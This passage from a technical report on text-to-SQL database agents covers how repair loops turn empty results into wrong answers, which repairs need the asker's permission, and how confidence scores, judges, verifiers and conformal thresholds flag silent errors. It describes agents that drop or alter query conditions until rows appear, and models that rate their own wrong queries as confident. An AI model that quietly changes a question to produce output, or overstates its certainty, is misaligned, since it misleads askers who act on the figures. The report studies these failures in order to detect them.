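Whether an empty result suggests a wrong query depends on the questions people ask. Xie and colleagues call a combination of conditions that returns no rows "definitely unsuitable", but they also note that a large portion of the queries in Spider return nothing, and they give this as the reason their probes helped less there. People at a company often ask about exceptions, such as overdue invoices or failed inspections, and hope there are none.

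Accuracy scores can also hide these mistakes. If a benchmark compares only results, a faulty query that matches nothing counts as correct whenever the reference result is empty. An agent that filters on the status "returned" could be marked correct on the Spokane question and then give the wrong answer for Tacoma.

### How repair produces a wrong answer

When the true answer is zero, any rows an agent gets by changing its query are wrong, so an agent that keeps trying until rows appear can be right only if it runs out of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of producing rows, the chance of a wrong answer after six attempts is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent.

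Whether such a loop helps overall depends on how many empty results are true zeros. Let *z* be that share, *r* the chance that the loop turns a wrong empty result into the right answer, and *w* the chance that it turns a true zero into a wrong answer. The loop improves accuracy only if

(1 − z)r > zw.

If *r* is 50 percent and *w* is 74 percent, the loop does more harm than good once true zeros make up more than about 40 percent of empty results. On a benchmark with hardly any true zeros, *z* is close to zero and the loop looks harmless. The formula also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although an asker who receives an invented list of returned orders may act on it, perhaps by calling the customers.

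The easiest way to make a query return rows is to remove a condition, and models sometimes do this unprompted. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model's first query fails because it lacks a join. The model then adds the join but drops the filter on the order number, so the new query runs but returns the district of every account. An agent that only checks for error messages would accept this result.

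A query can also have one condition too many. *MCI-SQL* reports that when a query returns NULL, models tend to add a filter that excludes missing values. If a manager asks for the amount of the latest order and that amount hasn't been recorded yet, the filtered query returns the amount of the previous order instead. *MCI-SQL* tells the model to reconsider its choice of column, and not to add the filter unless the question asks for it.

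A repaired query can mislead even if a benchmark would accept it. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a query is meant to return the number of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price meals at the school with the highest reading score. It returns nothing because that school, which scored 653, has no row in the meals table. The preferred version joins the tables first and then takes the highest remaining score, which gives 136 pupils at a school that scored 642. Xie and colleagues treat the empty result as the error, but someone who wanted the figure for the top school would get another school's figure. It would be more useful to tell them that the top school's meal data is missing.

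### Which repairs need permission

In all these cases, the agent's only reason for the change was that it produced rows. A repair needs separate evidence, such as a glossary entry, a stored value or a documented key, and the agent should consult the asker whenever a repair would change the question. This suggests three levels of permission for repairs.

| Permission | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
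| None needed | Correct letter case, spaces or leading zeros when exactly one stored value then matches; correct a join that contradicts the schema | "tacoma" becomes "Tacoma" |
| Make the change and disclose it | Replace the asker's word with a code that the documentation defines | "returned" becomes RTN |
| Ask first | Use a similar value or another column; widen or remove a condition; choose between several matching values | "Boise" becomes "Spokane", or March becomes the whole first quarter |

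If the agent changed only the capitalization of a search term, it should log the change but doesn't need to tell the asker. It should tell the asker how it interpreted a code, because the documentation may be out of date or the code may cover more than the asker means. For example, a manager who knows that RTN also covers exchanges can object if the answer reads "One order, counting the status RTN as returned." If no documentation defines RTN, the agent has only a guess based on three letters, and it should check that guess with someone who knows the data, who may not be the asker.

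The agent needs approval to use loose text matching, unless it does so only to find candidates. A loose pattern left in the final query can match the wrong values, as when a search for MALE in the Data Agent Benchmark also matched FEMALE. If the search finds a single stored value that differs only in format from the one requested, the agent can filter on that exact value without approval. The agent must never relax an access rule, even if the asker approves.

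Code can enforce most of these limits. Guo and colleagues convert each query into a structured list of its parts, such as tables, joins and filters, and compare the lists before and after a repair. In the example of order 33333, their system detects that the filter is missing, rejects the repair and prompts the model to keep the existing conditions. The second attempt keeps the filter and passes. A company could use the same comparison for empty results. A removed filter or a changed date would trigger a question to the asker, and a changed status value would add a sentence to the answer. The comparison would show that "returned" had been changed to RTN, but the evidence that they mean the same thing would still have to come from the glossary or a person.

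The agent should also stop when it has completed the diagnosis, whether or not the query returns rows. If the values exist, the join works, the data has arrived and no rule hides any rows, the answer is zero and further attempts can only make it worse. If the agent can't complete a check, for example because nobody recorded when Phoenix last sent its orders, it should say so in its reply or escalate the case with its counts.

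## Scoring confidence in a query that has run

A silent error can occur even when the question is clear, the schema has the right columns and the database returns rows. The Northwest query, for example, returned $550 instead of $520. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) checked queries for 800 BIRD questions and found that whether a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than guessing (AUROC 0.500).

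A confidence score therefore needs other evidence. The main sources differ in what they require.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its query is right | An extra line in the prompt |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model preferred each piece of the query | A model that reveals them |
| Agreement | How many sampled queries return the same result | Several model runs for each question |
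| Checks on the query and data | Whether joins, filters and numbers fit the database | The schema, the stored data and some code |
| A judge | Another model's rating of the finished query | At least one more model call |
| A trained verifier | Similarity to queries already marked right or wrong | Labelled queries, preferably from the same database |

### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) tested three versions on Spider and BIRD with four models. The model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its query, after reasoning step by step, or after also seeing the query's result. AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, only slightly better than guessing.

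Calibration was worse. Researchers usually summarise it as **expected calibration error** (ECE). They group answers by score, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the earlier example of ten invented answers, the gap was 0.08 for the five highest scores and 0.11 for the five lowest, so the ECE is about 0.10. On BIRD, the plain version of stated confidence had an ECE between 0.52 and 0.59, mostly because the models were overconfident.

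The model remains overconfident even when it reviews its query first. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini check and revise each of its queries, then state its confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.1 to 46.8 percent, but the model gave 99 percent of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9. An agent that escalated only answers below 0.9 would send about 1 percent of them to people, and more than half of the rest would be wrong.

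In *SQLENS*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet a yes-or-no question about whether queries it had written were correct. The model flagged only 10 percent of the wrong queries it had produced from a plain prompt. When it instead gave a probability that each query was correct, with 0.5 or lower counted as a warning, it flagged under 3 percent. The researchers attribute these low rates to a model's bias towards its own output.

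### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. These probabilities can show uncertainty that isn't stated in the model's output. For example, if the model wrote order_date with a probability of 0.55 and ship_date had 0.44, it was almost as likely to write a different query.

A program can score a whole query by multiplying or averaging its token probabilities. Suppose a query has 40 tokens, 39 with a probability of 0.99 and one doubtful column name with 0.40. The product is 0.27 and the average is 0.98. The average hides the doubtful column, but the product falls as queries get longer, even when no token is doubtful. A query of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a product of 0.37.

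Both methods also count choices that make no difference to the result. A model may split its probability between SELECT and select, or between two ways of writing "not equal". Entezari Maleki and colleagues correct for this with a syntax-aware score that ignores extra spaces, redundant brackets and optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of equivalent spellings and orderings. The score then depends mostly on table names, column names, values and conditions. In one of their examples, the model gave the opening SELECT of a correct query that counts comments a probability of only 0.20. The ordinary average for the query was 0.79, while the syntax-aware average was above 0.99.

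### Agreement among sampled queries

An agent can also write several queries for the same question and count how many return the same result. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, because a model that splits its probability between two columns will sometimes use one and sometimes the other. Here are ten invented queries for the Northwest question.

| Result | Queries | How they read the data |
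|---|---|---|
| $520 | 6 | Order date, region of the store |
| $550 | 2 | Ship date, region of the store |
| $540 | 1 | Order date, region of the customer |
| $440 | 1 | As for $520, but without the returned order |

The agreement score is the share of sampled queries whose result matches the one the agent shows:

A = (number of samples that match the shown result) / (number of samples).

The score is 0.6 for $520 and would be 0.2 if the agent had shown $550. A similar score, based on the entropy of the groups, is 0.53 in both cases because it measures only how scattered the results are. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, prove that the entropy score has this limitation. In their data, the limitation rarely mattered, and switching between the two scores changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

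The program also needs a rule for when two results match. One query might return each store's name and total while another returns only the totals. Venkat and Anjali count these as matching if they have the same number of rows and the narrower result equals some of the columns in the wider one.

Researchers disagree about whether to compare results. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that grouping queries by result worked better than grouping them by the tables and columns they used or by text similarity. Richardson, however, got a higher AUROC from counting queries with identical text (0.675) than from counting identical results (0.613). This may be because different faulty queries can return the same wrong result, such as zero. Low agreement also doesn't show whether the question or the query is at fault. CLUES is meant to distinguish the two.

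### Ten queries with the same mistake

Now suppose a manager asks for net revenue in March. All ten queries add up the orders placed in March, leave out the returned one and get $610, so the agreement score is 1.0. But the retailer's finance department counts an order as revenue on the day it ships, and nobody has written that rule down where the agent can find it. Under that rule, order 502 belongs to March and order 507 to April, so the correct figure is $640.

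Venkat and Anjali describe a real case at a government organisation that records hazardous materials. Asked how many pounds of water were used each year, their company's system added up quantities from tables built for storage reports, which record the whole weight of products that contain water. It reported 329,949 pounds for 2024. Repeated runs used the same method. After an expert explained that usage means the water in products actually issued, the system returned 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The first figure clearly measured the wrong thing, although the two figures cover different periods and nobody has checked the second independently.

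Sampled queries often share the same mistake. On Spider, at least four of the five sampled queries agreed in 40 of the 73 cases where Venkat and Anjali's system was wrong. In a run on BIRD, at least four agreed in 107 of 249 such cases. Richardson found agreement less useful on simple questions (AUROC 0.638), where the model was often unanimous and wrong, than on questions with more complicated logic (0.690).

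### Results on Spider and BIRD

Entezari Maleki and colleagues compared all these scores on the same two benchmarks. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Score | Needs token probabilities | Spider AUROC | Spider ECE | BIRD AUROC | BIRD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence, after reasoning and seeing the result | No | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
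| Agreement on results | No | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| All tokens, product | Yes | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| All tokens, average | Yes | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Syntax-aware, product | Yes | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Syntax-aware, average | Yes | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The syntax-aware product did best on Spider for all four models, and the syntax-aware average did best on BIRD, probably because BIRD's queries are longer. A company would have to test which one suits its own queries, and it would need access to the model's token probabilities. Open models and some providers' interfaces give this access, but Richardson notes that Anthropic's does not.

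The syntax-aware average's lead over agreement may be smaller for queries that have already run. The scores in the table include feedback from executing the query. If that feedback mainly marks down queries that fail, it adds nothing once a query has returned rows. Without it, the syntax-aware average on BIRD scored 0.68 against 0.67 for agreement with GPT-3.5, and 0.64 against 0.66 with DeepSeek 6.7B. Richardson, using plain token probabilities on BIRD, found no significant difference between them and agreement. All these measurements also depend on the contents of the test databases, since a faulty query can return the right result by luck.

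### A second opinion on the query

Agreement shows only that a model is consistent. A judge, meaning a language model that reads the question, the schema and the finished query, can detect when the query calculates the wrong thing. Richardson tested three judges on queries written by GPT-4o-mini. The judges did not run the queries.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on query text | 0.675 | 0.21 |
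| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o-mini, judging its own queries, reached 0.724. The combination did best because the two larger judges made different mistakes, with a correlation of only 0.43 between their scores. Neither judge's raw score was usable as a probability, but the combined score had low calibration error because it was fitted to queries with known answers.

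GPT-4o as judge had a higher AUROC than agreement on nearly every kind of query, including those GPT-4o-mini most often got wrong. Only 28 percent of GPT-4o-mini's queries were right when the question called for a ratio or percentage, whereas the number of joins hardly affected accuracy. On those arithmetic questions, the judge had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.716 for agreement. Agreement did better only on queries that group rows, such as sales by store, where it scored 0.651 and the judge 0.609.

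A judge should probably be at least as capable as the model it checks. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries from the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC fell to 0.677.

A small model trained to recognise faulty queries costs less to run than a large judge. Richardson trained several such verifiers on 6,400 queries marked right or wrong. They reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training but only 0.66 to 0.67 on unseen ones, while GPT-4o without this training averaged 0.71. Neither a larger model, nor more varied schemas, nor explanations from a strong judge closed the gap. A verifier therefore suits a company with a stable database and a stock of checked answers, but it may need retraining whenever the company adds a new data source.

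### Pointing to the suspect part

A reviewer who receives a score of 0.4 still has to search the whole query for the problem. SQLENS, developed by Gong and colleagues, instead flags particular clauses. Nine of its 14 signals come from the database and the query's structure, and five come from a language model.

In the paper's main example, someone asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The query searches for "jesenik" in lower case and for the gender "Female", although the table stores F. It also joins client numbers to account numbers, which are unrelated. The query returns 0, but the right answer is 26. Correcting only the two values would give 23, which is believable enough that a reviewer could miss the faulty join. With a warning about the join, the reviewer knows where to look.

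SQLENS combines the signals without needing queries already marked right or wrong. Each signal votes on each query, and a statistical model estimates the signals' reliability from how they agree with one another. SQLENS then trains a classifier using the resulting estimates as labels. Gong and colleagues tested SQLENS on BIRD queries from four systems, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System that wrote the queries | Errors caught by yes-or-no self-check | Errors caught by SQLENS | Share of SQLENS alarms that were genuine | SQLENS AUROC |
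|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 49% | 58% | 0.62 |
| DIN-SQL | 43% | 76% | 82% | 0.81 |
| MAC-SQL | 8% | 45% | 63% | 0.64 |
| CHESS | 16% | 45% | 53% | 0.63 |

The figures for DIN-SQL are high because only about 39 percent of its queries were correct. Filters that matched nothing revealed 47 percent of DIN-SQL's errors, but only 11 percent of those made by CHESS, the most accurate of the four. For CHESS, nearly half of SQLENS's alarms were false.

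The signals need to be combined because individual ones can miss most errors or raise many false alarms. Warnings about joins on unrelated columns were right over 90 percent of the time but caught at most 2 percent of the errors. Warnings about unnecessary tables caught more errors, but between a quarter and a half of these warnings were false, because an extra table often leaves the result unchanged.

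*TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Oracle that keeps the evidence behind each score. The verifier calculates 67 features of a question and its query. Ten concern ambiguity in the question, five cover what the question requires, and 32 record whether the documentation supports the query's tables, joins, dates and business terms. Another ten describe the query's structure, and the last ten compare the query with the request. Ordinary code extracts the structure, while language models supply most of the other evidence. Seven small decision trees then turn the features into a probability.

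TraceSQL had an AUROC of 0.645 on 1,521 queries from 11 BIRD databases that were not in its training data, compared with 0.583 for GradeSQL-7B, a trained verifier that returns only a score. The judges in Richardson's study scored higher, though on different queries. TraceSQL accepted only 60 percent of BIRD's reference queries. Some rejections may be justified, since other researchers have found errors in BIRD, but an agent with this verifier would probably send its reviewer many correct answers.

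A traceable score can still be wrong. In one case, the question asked for the top three drivers in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix and their points. The query returned the wrong result, but TraceSQL gave it a 57 percent chance of being correct. The tables, joins and ranking had all passed their checks, so a reviewer who followed the evidence would have found nothing flagged. Several of the features that most influence the score only record whether a query uses a common operation, such as removing duplicates or limiting the number of rows. These features may help predict errors, but a reviewer can't use them to work out what to fix.

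### Auditing a score built from many signals

Companies often combine such signals by judgement, choosing weights and thresholds that seem reasonable. Venkat and Anjali audited a score of this kind that their own company, Numberz.ai, attaches to database answers. It was a weighted average of up to five components:

| Component | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.30 | Tables exist, joined columns share values, placeholder codes such as -1 don't appear as data |
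| Numbers | 0.20 | Figures in the written answer occur in the results |
| Safety | 0.20 | The answer makes no unsupported claims, and sampled queries agree |
| Retrieval | 0.20 | Evidence from documents (not used in the audit) |
| Completeness | 0.10 | The answer covers every part of the question |

The system showed answers that scored at least 0.80, showed those between 0.60 and 0.80 with a warning, and withheld the rest. A serious failure capped an answer's score at 0.59, so the system withheld that answer however well it did otherwise.

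The researchers first ran the system on BIRD with GPT-5.1, taking five samples per question. Of 1,515 labelled answers, 72.9 percent were right. The confidence score had an AUROC of only 0.624, and using it to screen answers held back 35.7 percent of the right ones and 43.7 percent of the wrong ones.

Most of the damage came from the safety component, which took the lower of two values. One was based on agreement among five samples and had an AUROC of 0.696 by itself. The other dropped to zero if a language model found any unsupported claim, even in the commentary around the number. The system's prompt encouraged such commentary, and one answer added that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" based on a single count. One such remark was enough to make the system withhold the answer, even when all five samples agreed. Taking the lower value cut the AUROC to 0.620.

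The checks looked much better on artificial errors. The researchers altered right answers in eight ways, 60 times each. The system withheld every answer with an invented table, a bad join, a placeholder code or a wrong number, and 70 to 90 percent of those with subtler errors such as a wrong time period. However, it would have withheld some of these answers even without the alterations, and it caught fewer than half of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced on its own. A vendor's demonstration with planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many real errors its checks will catch.

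Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule. The system shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five samples agree, shows it with a warning if three agree, and withholds it otherwise. The checks can only make this outcome stricter. Before producing any answers for Spider, they fixed this rule and four predictions about how it would perform there. GPT-5.1 got 92.6 percent of 983 labelled answers right on Spider.

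| Spider results | Original score | New rule | Agreement alone | New rule plus empty-result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.749 | 0.767 |
| Right answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Answers shown without a warning | 49.7% | 73.6% | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

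Two predictions held. The new rule ranked answers better than the original score, raising AUROC by 0.159 (95 percent interval 0.097 to 0.221). It also withheld far fewer right answers without lowering the accuracy of the answers it showed. But it showed more wrong answers as well, so part of the improvement came from withholding fewer answers overall.

The other two predictions failed. On BIRD, answers based on an empty result were right only 3 to 7 percent of the time, and the researchers expected empty results to be a strong warning on Spider too. On Spider, such answers were right 73.0 percent of the time. The gap from overall accuracy was 19.6 points, less than the 30 the researchers had required. They have not established the cause, but one possibility is that more of Spider's questions have empty correct answers. They also expected the checks to improve on agreement alone, as the checks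 had on BIRD, but agreement alone scored higher on Spider, though the difference could be due to chance.

The checks caught few wrong answers relative to the number of right ones they flagged. On Spider, they removed 166 answers from the group shown without a warning, and 157 of those were right. The nine wrong ones moved to the group shown with a warning, so the checks did not cause the system to withhold any more wrong answers. On a second BIRD run, a larger share of the answers they moved were wrong, 46 of 264. Both benchmarks have fairly clean databases, and the checks might be more useful on messy company data.

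The Spider test is weaker evidence than its advance planning suggests. The BIRD results had already shown where the original score went wrong, which made the main prediction fairly safe. The researchers lost the original test program and some of its prompts, and rebuilt them before the Spider run. They had set 100 wrong answers as the minimum for a useful test and got 73. Their record of the plan was private at the time, so outsiders can't confirm its date.

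A language model also decided which answers were right. When the researchers rebuilt this labeller, measured accuracy on the first BIRD run rose from 72.9 to 82.6 percent, although the answers were the same. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with the model on all of them, but ten is too few to establish that its labels are reliable. The new rule beat the original score under every set of labels, including the strict test of whether the results matched the reference exactly. Whether it beat agreement alone depended on which labels were used.

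### Which signals to combine

The most useful signals to add to the agreement score come from a different model. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once and compared its results with GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 was right about 97 percent of the time when the results matched and 81 percent of the time when they differed, which happened on 28 percent of the questions. Using the second model to break ties in the agreement score raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, and the gain held under the strict labels.

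Averaging the agreement score with a judge's rating raised AUROC further, to 0.837, but this result is less certain. The judge was GPT-5.1, which had also written the answers, and the labeller came from the same provider. Under the strict labels, the gain was only 0.027 and could be due to chance. Richardson's results suggest that a judge from another provider would do better. Neither of these tests was in the plan fixed in advance.

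A reasonable design would therefore sample several queries from one model, get another query from a second model, and have the second model judge the answer. The company could then fit the weights to answers its own analysts have checked. Token probabilities are easy to add where they are available. Stated confidence adds too little to be worth including.

The checks on joins, filters and numbers are probably more useful as separate warnings than as part of the score. If the agent finds a placeholder code in a total, a reviewer needs to know, regardless of the other signals. Unsupported commentary also needs correcting, but it is weak evidence about whether the figure is right.

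This design uses several times as much compute as a single answer. Five samples took about 23 model calls and 171,000 input tokens per BIRD question, with a median time of 18 seconds when they ran in parallel. Questions that a fixed template covers would not need this design.

None of these signals would reliably catch the $610 revenue figure. Nothing in the model's input suggests that the order date is the wrong one to use, so the token probabilities are high and the samples agree. A second model given the same schema will probably make the same choice. The joins are valid, the figure matches the query's result, and the judge was not given the finance department's rule. The same problem arises when the data is wrong, for example because a store's orders have not arrived or a column is no longer used. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a location column that an organisation stopped filling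 in years ago, so that a count of sites returns 2 instead of 213.

They propose turning approved definitions into checks. For example, given a rule that revenue is counted by ship date, a program could reject any revenue query that filters on the order date. They have not yet tested whether such checks would reject more wrong answers than right ones. The checks can also enforce only written rules, so people who know the data have to look for unwritten ones by inspecting some of the answers that every signal rates as safe.

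## Setting the threshold and checking what it guarantees

To use a confidence score, a company must set a threshold, which is the lowest score at which the agent may answer. It can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of errors with the cost of reviews, or by limiting the share of questions the agent answers incorrectly. Either way, it needs a set of questions for which people have marked the agent's answers right or wrong.

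### Weighing errors against reviews

Let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer, *R* the cost of a review, *e* the share of escalated cases that reviewers get wrong, and *p* the chance that the agent's own answer is wrong. Answering costs *pW* on average. Escalating costs *R*, plus *eW* for the reviewers' mistakes. The agent should therefore answer when pW < R + eW, or

p < R/W + e.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $200 and a review costs $15. If reviewers never make mistakes, the agent should answer when its chance of being wrong is below 7.5 percent, which means a confidence above 92.5 percent. If reviewers get 10 percent of cases wrong, the company gains less from each review, so the limit rises to 17.5 percent and the agent should answer when its confidence is above 82.5 percent.

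*e* should be estimated from escalated cases, which are probably harder than average. The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err whether the agent was right or wrong. That may hold for an analyst who starts from scratch, but one who only checks the agent's query may err mainly by approving bad ones. If such a reviewer misses a share *q* of the wrong answers and never changes a right one to a wrong one, the limit becomes R/((1 − q)W). With *q* at 10 percent, the agent should answer above 91.7 percent confidence rather than 82.5 percent.

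No single value of *W* suits every question. Assuming perfect reviewers, the agent can answer when its confidence is above 50 percent if a manager wants a rough figure for a conversation and a mistake would cost $30. If the figure is going into a published report and a mistake would cost $5,000, the agent needs 99.7 percent confidence.

The rule fails if the scores are not calibrated, because it treats each score as the probability that the answer is right. Suppose answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 80 percent of the time. The agent will give them without review, at an average cost of $40 each, when a review would have cost $15. Stated confidence is especially risky because models tend to be overconfident.

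A company can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold that would have cost least on its labelled questions. This method requires only that higher scores tend to go with right answers. The table shows the method applied to the ten invented answers from the start of the report, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Lowest score answered | Answered | Wrong | Escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
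| None answered | 0 | 0 | 10 | $150 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $135 |
| 0.92 | 2 | 0 | 8 | $120 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 5 | $275 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 4 | $260 |
| All answered | 10 | 4 | 0 | $800 |

The best threshold here is 0.92, slightly below the 0.925 that the formula gives. Ten answers are far too few for a real decision, because one more error can move the best threshold a long way.

### Penalties in TrustSQL

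Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, introduced this trade-off into text-to-SQL benchmarks, which until then had given no credit for declining. Their score depends on a penalty, *c*:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | Not possible | −c | 1 |

If a question is known to be answerable, answering it gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is about 91 percent for a penalty of c = 10. The cost rule with perfect reviewers gives the same threshold when c = W/R − 1, so W = $200 and R = $15 correspond to a penalty of about 12.

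The penalty changed the results substantially. One system used GPT-4o to filter out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 to write the queries. Its score on questions about flights fell from 88.9 percent with no penalty to −2.5 percent with a penalty of 10, because about 9 percent of its responses were wrong. When GPT-4o also checked the finished queries, the penalized score rose to 51.4 percent, the highest on any of the four datasets. But a system that declined every question would have scored 50 percent, since half the questions were unanswerable.

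The checked system got its 51.4 percent by answering few questions. It answered only 9 percent of the answerable flight questions correctly and declined nearly all the others. Current models would do better, but such a score depends heavily on the mix of questions. At a company where 5 percent of questions are unanswerable, declining everything would score 5 percent.

### Conformal risk control

A company that can't put a price on a wrong answer may still be able to set a limit, such as wrong answers to at most 10 percent of questions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to find a threshold that meets such a limit on average, whether or not the scores are calibrated. For a database agent, the method works as follows:

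1. Collect *n* questions like those the agent will receive, let it answer them all, and have people mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Pick a possible threshold and count the wrong answers that score at or above it. Call this number *k*. Wrong answers below the threshold don't count, because the agent would escalate them.
3. Calculate (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and use the lowest one for which the result is no higher than the target. If none qualifies, escalate everything.

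With 200 labelled questions and a target of 10 percent, (k + 1)/201 must be at most 0.10, where k is the number of wrong answers the threshold lets through, so k can be at most 19.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as one the agent will get wrong. If the next question comes from the same source as the 200 labelled ones, each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. Someone who knew all 201 outcomes could set the threshold so that at most 20 wrong answers got through. The new question would then have at most a 20 in 201 chance of being one of them, which is just under 10 percent. Because of the added 1, the threshold from the four steps is never lower than this one, so it is at least as safe.

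The proof works because raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. However, raising it can increase selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those the agent gives. In the ten-answer example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.88 leaves one wrong answer but reduces the number of answers from five to three, so selective risk rises from 20 to 33 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by a wide margin when raising the threshold can increase the measure of error.

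### What the limit covers

The 10 percent limit therefore applies to all questions, including those the agent escalates. If the agent answers 60 percent of questions and gives wrong answers to 10 percent of all questions, 10 in every 60 answers, or 16.7 percent, are wrong. At 30 percent coverage, one answer in three could be wrong without breaking the limit. An asker told of a 10 percent error limit will probably assume it covers only the answers they see. The limit also doesn't count reviewers' mistakes.

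The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of labelled questions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it may not hold for the particular threshold a company uses. With 200 labelled questions, 19 wrong answers above the threshold and no tied scores, the true rate for that threshold will usually be between 6 and 14 percent. In nearly half of such samples it will be above 10 percent.

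A company that wants more assurance can require a high probability that selective risk is below the target, which is much stricter. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses this version but also calls it conformal risk control. Suppose a threshold lets the agent answer 120 of the 200 labelled questions. To be 90 percent confident that at most 10 percent of the agent's answers are wrong, the company can accept only 7 wrong answers among the 120.

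Trying many thresholds until one passes would weaken this guarantee, because a bad threshold might pass by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by testing thresholds from highest to lowest and stopping at the first one that fails.

### How much the agent must escalate

A low target for selective risk can force an agent to escalate many questions, however good its score is. Let *m* be the share of answers that would be wrong if the agent answered everything, and *a* the target. At best, the agent escalates only questions it would have got wrong. If it escalates a share *x* of all questions, then m − x of them still get wrong answers, out of the 1 − x that it answers. Selective risk is at or below the target only if

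x ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a).

In Chen, Song and Li's test, GPT-5.5 without hints gave wrong results for about 38 percent of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions. An agent with that error rate would have to escalate at least 31 percent of questions to bring selective risk, the share of unescalated answers that are wrong, down to 10 percent. It would have to escalate at least 28 percent to keep unescalated wrong answers to 10 percent of all questions.

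Four of the ten answers in the invented example are wrong, so the agent must escalate at least 33 percent of answers to meet a 10 percent error target. The actual share is higher because, with real scores, the agent also escalates some right answers. Here, answer C is wrong but has a high score, so the agent would have to escalate eight of the ten.

Kotte recommends estimating *m* first. If a company finds that its agent would have to escalate at least half of all questions, a better threshold can't solve the problem. The company must either get a more accurate agent or accept a higher error rate.

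### When future questions differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. A change in the mix of questions can break them. Suppose 80 percent of questions are about sales, where 5 percent get a wrong answer, and 20 percent are about finance, where 30 percent do. The overall error rate is 10 percent. If the finance department uses the agent more and the mix becomes half sales and half finance, the error rate rises to 17.5 percent, even though the agent and the data have not changed.

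Salem and colleagues observed this effect with three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47 percent of trials. They then set a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions within one subject. On the easier of two benchmarks, two of the models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark, one of those two models declined to answer any questions.

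Separate thresholds also need more labelled questions. Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30. With a group of 30, the agent must get every answer right to meet a 10 percent limit at 90 percent confidence. Guaranteeing the limit for several groups at once is even harder.

Larger changes in the data make a threshold less reliable. Kotte tested language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. When he set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help at any of the seven speeds he tried. It would also be hard for a database agent to do, because nobody knows at the time which of its answers are silent errors.

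A database agent's labelled questions can become outdated when someone renames a column, adds a data source, edits the prompt or replaces the model. They can also be unrepresentative from the start. For example, a set collected from complaints contains mostly errors that somebody noticed. Twenty wordings of the same question also provide less information than 20 different questions.

### When the labels are wrong

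Even if future questions match the labelled ones, the limit applies only to errors as the labels define them. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested how much this matters. They used 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider, and four models trained to write SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system answered with a query that returned the most common result and used the agreement score as its confidence score.

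The researchers set the threshold on half the questions, using conformal risk control with a 10 percent target, and measured errors on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits. A program labelled the answers in two ways. The usual method runs the answer and the benchmark's reference query on the one database that comes with the benchmark, and counts the answer as right if the results match. The stricter method also runs both queries on a test suite of 24 to 59 artificial databases for each schema, and requires the results to match on all of them.

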